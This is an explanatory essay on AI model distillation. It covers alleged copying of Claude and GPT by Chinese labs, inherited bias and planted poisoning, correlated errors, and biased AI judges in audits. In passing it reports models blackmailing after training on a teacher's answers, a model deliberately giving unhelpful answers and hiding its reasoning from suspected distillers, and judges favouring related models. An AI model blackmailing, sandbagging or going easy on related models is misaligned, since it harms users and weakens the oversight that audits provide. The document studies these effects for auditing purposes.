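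If these allegations are right, Claude was a teacher for all five companies, and GPT models were teachers for four of them. The agencies also accuse a sixth company, StepFun, of copying reasoning and coding abilities. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as describing distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, the observations of other firms. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't inspect these records. OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Both Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to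 argue for controls on chip exports to China.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment, and none of the six companies in the advisory replied to The Next Web. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the agencies' allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. He calls the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and points out that distillation is common throughout the industry. SenseTime is one of the seven companies Anthropic later named.

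### How much the copying could have achieved

Even if all the exchanges took place, the students may not have learned much from them. Techzine cautions that the Alibaba campaign may not have succeeded, because newer models have defences. When Claude Fable 5 detects an attempt at distillation, it hides its reasoning and gives deliberately unhelpful answers. But Anthropic says that Alibaba targeted two older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic also says that its own research found substantial gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

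The alleged volumes are large enough to transfer some behaviour. Google DeepMind passed date confusion and blackmail to a student model by training it on answers to only 10,000 prompts, and 28.8 million exchanges is 2,880 times as many. But an exchange isn't always a training example. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers in some of them, and Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems. A laboratory also trains its models on a lot of other text. The number of exchanges therefore gives little idea of how much of a student's behaviour comes from Claude.

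The subject of the exchanges also matters. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that the June campaign concentrated on software engineering, long tasks and the reasoning a model needs to act on its own. Students might therefore resemble Claude more when they write a program than when they assess a job application. But the resemblance could extend to other tasks, since students have picked up traits from answers on unrelated subjects.

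Two models can also seem alike because one model is answering under both names. According to Infobae, Anthropic claims that Moonshot secretly sent about 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. If so, a customer who used Claude to check one of those answers would have been checking Claude against itself, even if Kimi had learned nothing from Claude.

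One proposed defence against distillation could create new shared errors. The US agencies suggest that providers secretly make subtle changes to the answers they give suspected distillers. If several developers train on answers altered in the same way, their models could share mistakes that the teacher doesn't make for its ordinary customers. The Next Web points out that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers.

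### What happens to a teacher's bias

A social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people. A student may inherit its teacher's bias, amplify it or lose it.

DistilBERT is a version of Google's language model BERT that is 40% smaller but kept 97% of its performance, according to Techzine. In an early study, *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate from the Perspective of DistilBERT*, Ahn and colleagues (2022) found that DistilBERT was also more gender-biased than BERT. They reduced this added bias with a form of mixup, which trains a model on blends of examples, without much effect on DistilBERT's general performance.

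A small student can develop a bias even if its teacher has none. Suppose 80% of the nurses in a set of texts are women, and an earlier sentence in each text shows whether the nurse is a man or a woman. A large teacher uses that sentence and always chooses the right pronoun. A small student that can't use it learns only that "she" is correct 80% of the time. If the student samples its answers, it calls 80% of the male nurses "she", and if it always gives its most likely answer, it calls all of them "she". Several small students could share this bias even if they had different teachers, because they all miss the same information.

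Distillation doesn't always make bias worse. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2025) found that it significantly changed accuracy on up to 41% of an image classifier's categories. They also tested fairness between groups of people on photographs of faces and a set of hateful and inoffensive posts. Raising the distillation temperature made students fairer, and at high temperatures some became fairer than their teacher. Wang likewise concludes from earlier work that distillation affects bias unevenly across groups. A student's average score can therefore stay the same while its results improve for one group and worsen for another.

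For language models, some of the clearest evidence comes from biases that researchers planted. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) added 25 corrupted examples to a teacher's training data, or 0.25% of the total. In a test aimed at one task, the teacher gave biased responses 69.4% of the time and its students 76.9% of the time, so a student can show a fault more often than its teacher. The planted behaviours included advertising and insecure programming, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to racial or gender bias.

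Other researchers worry that students lose the training that protects against harmful or slanted answers. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards don't transfer when another laboratory distils it. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has argued that unauthorised distillation can remove protections meant to keep a model's answers politically neutral. If they are right, students of one teacher could share gaps in their safeguards that the teacher doesn't have.

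### Repairing a student after distillation

A developer that finds such a fault may be unable to repeat the distillation, especially if another company made the student and never released the training data. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) adjust the finished student instead. They tested their method on truthfulness and moral judgement but not on social bias. In principle, it could apply to any fault for which a developer can write pairs of good and bad answers.

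The method makes the good answers more likely than the bad ones while changing the student's other behaviour as little as possible. In simplified form, the new weights are

new weights = old weights − β (G + λI)⁻¹ g

where g gives the direction in which each weight must change, β sets the size of the correction, G measures how much each weight affects the student's predictions on ordinary text, and λ limits the overall change. Suppose two weights would help the repair equally, but the first has an effect of 9 on ordinary text and the second has no effect. With λ = 1, the first weight changes by β/10 and the second by β, so the repair mostly uses the weight that does least damage elsewhere. The researchers estimate G from a substitute set of texts, because they assume that the original distillation data is unavailable.

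They repaired three students of GPT-2, with 120 to 760 million parameters. The score they used compares the odds of the good and bad answers, and it improved by 5.3% to 8.6% for moral judgement and by 1.6% to 4.8% for truthfulness. The students became at most 1.56% worse at predicting text. These models are tiny by current standards. The scores also don't show how many answers changed, because a small shift in odds may leave the bad answer more likely than the good one.

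The method also repairs one student at a time. If a hundred models inherited a fault from one teacher, fixing the teacher would not fix the models. Their developers would have to distill each one again or repair it directly.

### One biased system or many

A stronger bias in one student is a different problem from the same bias in many students. Suppose three banks use AI to screen loan applications, and one wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants from a minority group while the other two wrongly reject 10% each. If their errors are unrelated, 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.3% of these applicants are rejected by all three. If each bank instead wrongly rejects the same 10%, the average rate of wrongful rejection falls from 16.7% to 10%, but the share of these applicants who can't get a loan from any of the three banks rises from 0.3% to 10%.

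An audit that examines each bank separately would prefer the second case. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure that reveals its cost. They call the problem outcome homogenisation, which occurs when the same people or groups get bad results from every system. The measure is

outcome homogenisation = observed rate at which all systems fail the same person / rate expected if their failures were unrelated

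In the second case, the expected rate is 0.1³, or 0.1%, but the observed rate is 10%, so people are locked out 100 times as often as they would be if the errors were unrelated.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share components are more likely to fail the same people. Systems that shared training data reliably were, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for social groups. Comparing how often each system rejects women and men could therefore miss much of the problem. Results were mixed for systems built on the same pretrained model, and depended on how developers had adapted it. Distillation seems closer to the shared-data case, because a teacher's answers are a form of shared training data. But the researchers did not test distillation, and students that learn from separately collected answers share less than systems trained on identical data.

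### Five students and one teacher's mistakes

The risk depends on how many errors the students share. Suppose five student models are each wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, all five are wrong together on 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, of cases. Now suppose half of each model's errors come from a common teacher and are the same in all five. They are then wrong together on 5% of cases, about 5,000 times as often. Each model is still 90% accurate, so the change wouldn't appear in their individual scores.

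This example assumes that students copy the teacher's mistakes perfectly. Suppose instead that each student repeats only 60% of them, independently of the others, and that these copied mistakes still make up half of its errors. The teacher must then be wrong on 8.3% of cases, because 60% of 8.3% is 5%. All five students repeat the same mistake on 8.3% × 0.6⁵, or about 0.65%, of cases. That is far less than the 5% with perfect copying, but still about 650 times the rate for unrelated errors. Imperfect copying therefore reduces the danger considerably, especially when a person can consult many systems.

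Experiments give some reason to expect shared errors. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that distillation increased agreement more where the teacher was wrong than where it was right. They did not measure how often several students made the same mistake, so the realistic figure could be close to either example.

### Errors in common among existing models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a test in which models assessed CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing randomly among the wrong answers would agree 33% of the time.

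Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But large, accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. Customers who buy models from two leading companies may therefore get less protection against errors than they expect.

Shared teachers could explain some of this, but a model's company and architecture don't reliably show which teacher it had. Models from different companies may share a teacher, and the comparison would then wrongly count them as unrelated.

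Faulty questions may explain part of the correlation between accurate models' errors. If two models always give the right answer but the answer key is wrong for 3% of the questions, both will be marked wrong on exactly those questions, and their answers will match. As models become more accurate, such questions make up a larger share of their recorded errors. A highly plausible wrong option could have a similar effect.

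The researchers also used the models' assessments of CVs to simulate a job market, and the results were consistent with theoretical predictions about monoculture. An applicant's situation differs from that of a company using a second model to check the first, because the applicant may need only one favourable decision to get a job. Applicants are therefore harmed most when every employer makes the same mistake about them.

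### When a better algorithm produces worse results

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can also harm employers. Each employer can gain by switching to a more accurate algorithm, but if they all use the same one, they may hire weaker candidates overall.

In a simplified case, two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is strong. Each firm's recruiters rank her first 70% of the time and last the other 30%, and the two firms' errors are unrelated. The firms choose in random order, and the second takes the candidate it ranks highest among those left. If both rely on their recruiters, one of them hires the strong candidate 70% + 30% × 70% = 91% of the time.

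Now suppose that an algorithm ranks her first 85% of the time and last otherwise, but gives both firms the same ranking. If the other firm still uses recruiters, switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of hiring her from 45.5% to about 55%. If the other firm already uses the algorithm, switching raises the chance from about 40% to 42.5%. Both firms therefore have a reason to switch. But once both do, she gets a job only 85% of the time, because both firms pass her over whenever the algorithm ranks her last.

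A shared teacher could have the same effect without any of the employers knowing. Each could buy from a different company and believe it was getting an independent assessment, even though all the models they used were students of the same teacher. The effect would be weaker the more the students differed from one another, or the more the employers' instructions to them differed.

### What people gain from a good teacher

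A shared teacher can still leave most people better off. Suppose five models with unrelated errors are each wrong on 10% of cases. Their developers all switch to an excellent teacher, after which each model is wrong on only 2% of cases, but always the same 2%. The effect depends on how a person uses the models:

| Use | Failure rate with separate errors | Failure rate with a shared teacher |
|---|---|---|
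| Asks one model | 10% | 2% |
| Follows the majority of all five on a yes/no question | 0.86% | 2% |
| Needs at least one of the five to be right | 0.001% | 2% |

Most people probably put a question to only one chatbot, and for them the shared teacher is a clear improvement. It hurts people who relied on disagreement between models, or who could previously go to another company after a mistaken rejection. A developer that measures only average accuracy would not notice that harm.

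People also want some decisions to be consistent. Two offices that administer the same benefit should treat identical claims alike, even if they use different models. Consistency helps much less when the decision is wrong, although it can make the mistake easier to find because many people will encounter it. How much variety is appropriate therefore depends on whether the decision follows an agreed rule or requires a judgement on which competent people could differ.

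### Mixing several teachers

A developer can depend less on one model by collecting answers from several. If every developer uses the same mixture, the students still share the same teachers, but they can be less alike than if they had all copied one model.

Take the earlier example of two teachers with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), whose perfect students match 38% of the time if they share a teacher and 29% if they don't. If every developer draws half its training answers from each teacher, a student that learns the mixture perfectly has probabilities of (0.35, 0.3, 0.35). Two such students match 33.5% of the time. More generally, for K teachers in equal shares,

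match probability = (1/K) × average match of each teacher with itself + (1 − 1/K) × average match between different teachers

Mixing two teachers therefore removes half of the extra similarity caused by sharing a single teacher, and mixing ten removes nine-tenths of it. This reduction depends on the students giving varied answers. If each student always gives its most likely answer, all students of the same mixture will give the same answer.

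The benefit is also smaller for questions with right answers. Suppose three teachers are each wrong on 10% of yes/no questions, with unrelated errors. A student that learns from all three and gives its most likely answer follows the majority, which is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but every student of this mixture is wrong on the same 2.8% of questions. If three developers each used a different teacher instead, each student would be wrong on 10% of questions, but all three would be wrong together on only 0.1%.

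Real teachers also share some errors. If half of each teacher's errors fall on the same questions, the majority answer is wrong about 5.8% of the time instead of 2.8%. The teachers may even have learned from one another. If Anthropic's allegations are right, a developer that mixes answers from Claude, Qwen, Kimi and GLM is using Claude and three models that learned from it.

Mixing teachers can also spread a trait more widely. In Google DeepMind's experiment, a tiny share of Gemini's answers raised a student model's blackmail rate. If a developer trains a model on a small share of answers from every strong model, it may pick up some traits from each, and models from other developers that do the same may pick up the same traits.

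To keep their models from failing in the same ways, developers would have to choose different mixtures, or start from base models different enough that students depart from their teachers in different places. Competition makes the first option unlikely. As in the hiring example, a developer that gives up the best teacher for variety takes the whole loss in accuracy, while the benefit goes mostly to people who use its model alongside a competitor's.

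## Auditing models that share a teacher

Competition gives developers little reason to avoid the most popular teachers, so catching shared faults falls largely to auditors. An auditor can be a person, a fixed test or another language model. Shared teachers weaken audits because a model auditing a related model may be too lenient or miss a fault they share. Also, when many models learned from one teacher, the fact that they all pass a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

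### How many auditors a panel is worth

A second audit adds information only as far as its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose two auditors each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are unrelated, the second catches 90% of the faults the first missed. If 5.5% of all faults escape both auditors, the second catches only 45% of the faults the first missed.

The correlation between their errors, r, is then (5.5% − 1%) / (10% × 90%), or 0.5. A standard formula converts a panel of auditors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

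effective number of auditors = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Here n is the number of auditors and r is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. If each auditor's error has variance σ², the average of n uncorrelated errors has variance σ²/n, and correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is the number of uncorrelated auditors whose average error would have the same variance. Five auditors with r = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 uncorrelated ones, and adding more auditors with the same correlation can never raise the effective number above 1/r, or 2.

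In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

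Other researchers have applied the formula to different tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product descriptions for online shops. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had models choose the better of two answers.

| Panel | Number of judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
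| Product descriptions (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on average, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as unrelated judges would. Choosing judges from different companies did not help much in this test, where the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Kohli likewise found that keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of judges to 1.9. In *SynthAVE*, family mattered more, with a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

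None of these studies varied the judges' teachers, so they can't show how much of the correlation comes from distillation. Ambiguous questions could cause some of the correlation, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

The effective number also doesn't predict how accurate a panel's majority vote will be, because that depends on the judges' accuracy as well as their independence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% by themselves.

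### Judges that resemble the models they judge

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions, once as multiple choice and once without the options. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The similarity measure starts from the match probability and removes the agreement expected from accuracy. The judges then marked the open answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

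Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges and deserve high marks. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

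A judge can produce this pattern without favoring related models. Suppose it accepts an answer if and only if the answer matches its own, and that the judge and the model it grades are each wrong on 10% of yes/no questions. The model's score is then how often the two agree, which is 82% if their errors are unrelated and 91% if the correlation is 0.5. The model gains nine percentage points without being any more accurate, and the judge accepts 55% of the model's mistakes instead of 10%.

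Goel and colleagues could not establish that similarity causes the higher marks, because they had no way to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it worse. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, came closer by training the student models themselves. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned copies of a Mistral and a Qwen base model on each set of answers. The three teachers then compared the students' answers to new prompts.

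The bias score measures the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average win rate that two judges give that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over the two judges. The table shows the results for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, and for variations on that design.

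| Judge's relationship to the student's teacher | Bias score |
|---|---|
| The judge is the teacher | 23.6% |
| The teacher is itself a student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| The judge and teacher are from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| The judge and teacher are from different series by the same company | 2.8% |

The bias hardly weakened when another model came between the judge and the student. A developer that distils an open model may therefore get inflated scores from a commercial judge that taught the open model, even if the developer never used that judge's answers.

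However, the score between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero for both kinds of student. Because the score measures only the difference between the two judges, this may mean that neither was biased or that both had the same bias.

Li, Sun and colleagues asked the judges to recognise their own students' answers, and the judges did little better than chance. Style seems to explain much of the preference. In a later run, the score for GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove the students' style. The bias also grew steadily with the share of teacher-written answers in the training data, and the researchers found no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

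### Newer tests of family bias

Most later studies compare judges by family and don't vary the teacher. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open models, with no model judging its own answers. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others overstates bias when its family's answers are better. By that measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 percentage points and the Yi judge had none, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

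The researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Yi's answers got 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. By this measure, all four judges favored their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and controlling for human judgments of quality did not reduce the bias. Each judge also found its own family's text easier to predict, and controlling for this removed 61% of the bias. A student trained on its teacher's text is likely to write in a way the teacher finds predictable, so a teacher acting as judge could favor its student's answers for the same reason.

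Other results are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the bias was +3.8% for Gemma, +2.6% for Llama and −2.8% for Qwen. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent family advantage with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges. Auditors therefore can't apply a standard correction for family, even though a bias of a few points can change which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

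A related auditor may also be worse at correcting errors. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B answered factual questions that came with misleading cues. When the cue was an appeal to authority, a Qwen auditor raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%. GPT-4o was the better auditor on three of the four kinds of cue.

### When every student passes

Even an unrelated auditor can learn less than expected from testing several students of one teacher. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the teacher has a fault and that all five of its students inherited it, and the test misses the fault 30% of the time. After one student passes, the chance that the fault is present falls to 7%.

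If the test's misses are independent across students, five passes reduce the chance of a fault to 0.06%. But the students may all pass for the same reason, such as test prompts that don't bring out the fault in any of them. In that case, the last four tests add nothing, and the chance is still 7%.

In the experiment that passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models, the last students in all three chains still mentioned owls, but only when Qwen's default system prompt was present. An auditor who tested them only without that prompt would have missed the preference in all three.

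Running the same test on more students therefore helps less than varying the test. Auditors can change the system prompt, the language and the kind of task, so that one blind spot doesn't affect every result.

### When one failure points to others

A shared teacher can also make an auditor's work easier, because a fault found in one student suggests where to look in the others. How much this helps depends on how often students inherit the teacher's faults.

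Suppose 10% of teachers have a fault, students of a faulty teacher inherit it 60% of the time, and other students have it 1% of the time. Before any audit, the chance that a given student has the fault is 6.9%. After auditors find it in one student, the chance that another student of the same teacher has it is 52%. If students inherit the fault only 10% of the time, finding it in one student raises the chance for another from 1.9% to 5.7%. Checking the other students is still worthwhile, but most of them will not have the fault.

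The calculation assumes that each student inherits the fault independently, but the base model and later training can affect transfer. For example, training on Gemma's answers made Nemotron much more likely to blackmail, but a Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers almost never did. Auditors should therefore look first at students with similar base models and training data.

Auditors should also test the teacher, if they can. If the teacher doesn't have the fault, models that share the faulty student's base or its later training data are more promising places to look than the teacher's other students. If the teacher does have the fault, the other students could still have it even if tests on one or two find no sign of it.

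### What auditors need to know about lineage

To use such leads, an auditor needs the teacher's name and details such as its exact version, the base model, the subjects of the prompts, and whether developers used the same file of answers or collected their own. The auditor also needs this information about any model used as a judge.

Developers are the best source of information about which teachers their models learned from. Microsoft and Nvidia have named teachers of some of their models, but disclosure is uneven. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's 2025 template for this summary, developers state whether they trained on synthetic data, including data from distillation, and which models on the market generated it.

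A developer who accurately names a model's direct teachers may not name the teachers of those teachers, and *Preference Leakage* suggests that a judge's bias can extend to these indirect links. A company that has secretly distilled a competitor's model also has a reason not to disclose it.

When developers don't disclose which models theirs learned from, a model's false claims about its identity can offer a clue, but these claims are becoming less useful. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude in its answers about identity, while the open Qwen2.5 models mainly mentioned GPT, which suggests that one company's models may have learned from different sources. Developers are now correcting what their models call themselves, and the rate of false claims has fallen sharply between recent versions of some models. There is no evidence that the models' other answers have become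 less alike over the same period.

### Statistical tests of provenance

When developers don't disclose a model's lineage, auditors can try to infer it by comparing outputs. The next-token test by Wu and colleagues came close to identifying the base models of R1's students, but usually ranked a relative of the true base first. When they removed the true base from the candidates, the test still ranked another model from the same developer first every time. Some model will always be the closest match, so a ranking alone can't show that the real source is among the candidates.

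Models trained on the same data can also look as if one was derived from another. Pythia models that were trained separately on the same text, and share no weights, scored 0.48 with one another, while fine-tuned models scored 0.39 with their base models. Across all the models, a pair from the same lineage group scored higher than a pair from different groups 86% of the time. An auditor can use the score to choose which relationships to investigate, but not to prove that one exists.

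An auditor who compares every pair of models in a market can get many false positives. A hundred models make 4,950 pairs. Suppose 5% of these pairs share a teacher, and a test detects 80% of those but also flags 5% of the other pairs. The test will flag about 198 pairs correctly and about 235 wrongly, so more than half of the flagged pairs will not share a teacher.

These tests also need access that commercial providers may not give. Wu and colleagues' method works nearly as well with only the five most likely output tokens, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't return even those. A test that mostly detects a shared base model or shared data may also miss a shared teacher. To validate a test for shared teachers, researchers would need students with known teachers, and controls with the same base models and prompts but different teachers.

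### Choosing judges and checking them

An auditor who knows the models' lineages can start by choosing judges that don't share a teacher or base with the audited model or with one another. The next step is to measure how much the judges' errors overlap, since different brand names don't guarantee independence. To do this, the auditor tests every judge on a set of cases with trusted answers, records the errors and calculates r.

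The set has to be large enough for each judge to make many errors. Kohli's estimates became stable at about 200 items, but his judges were wrong on about a third of them, so each made roughly 65 errors. A judge that is wrong 8% of the time would need about 800 items to make that many. Even with 400 items, Hossain and colleagues could say only that the correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was probably between 0.42 and 0.68.

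A low average correlation among judges' votes doesn't guarantee that their majority decision is reliable. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors were concentrated in a group of judges that tended to fail together. The correlation among votes fell and the apparent effective number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority's decisions had become less reliable. Auditors should therefore also examine which judges fail together.

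Measuring overlap between judges can improve a panel with few changes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members of each. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and a measure of the panel's effective size rose by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, but largely duplicated others on the panel.

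Reviewers should check a random sample of the verdicts, including unanimous ones, because checking only disagreements misses the errors that all the judges share. Kohli's panel was wrong on 29 of its 319 unanimous verdicts, so a random sample of 100 of these would have contained about nine errors. If only 1% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, a reviewer needs to check about 300 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

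Human checks also contain errors. Two researchers who compared answers for *Who Judges Matters* reached the same verdict on only two-thirds of 400 items. But people's errors overlap less than models' do, and Kohli estimates that ten people are worth four to six independent judges. Human-labelled examples can also correct a model judge. In *Preference Leakage*, adjusting a judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced one measure of its bias from 17.8 to 7.3, while changing the prompt did not help.

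Auditors could share much of this work if developers published their models' results on each question, as Goel and colleagues recommend. Anyone could then calculate how often two models fail on the same questions, even without knowing the models' teachers.
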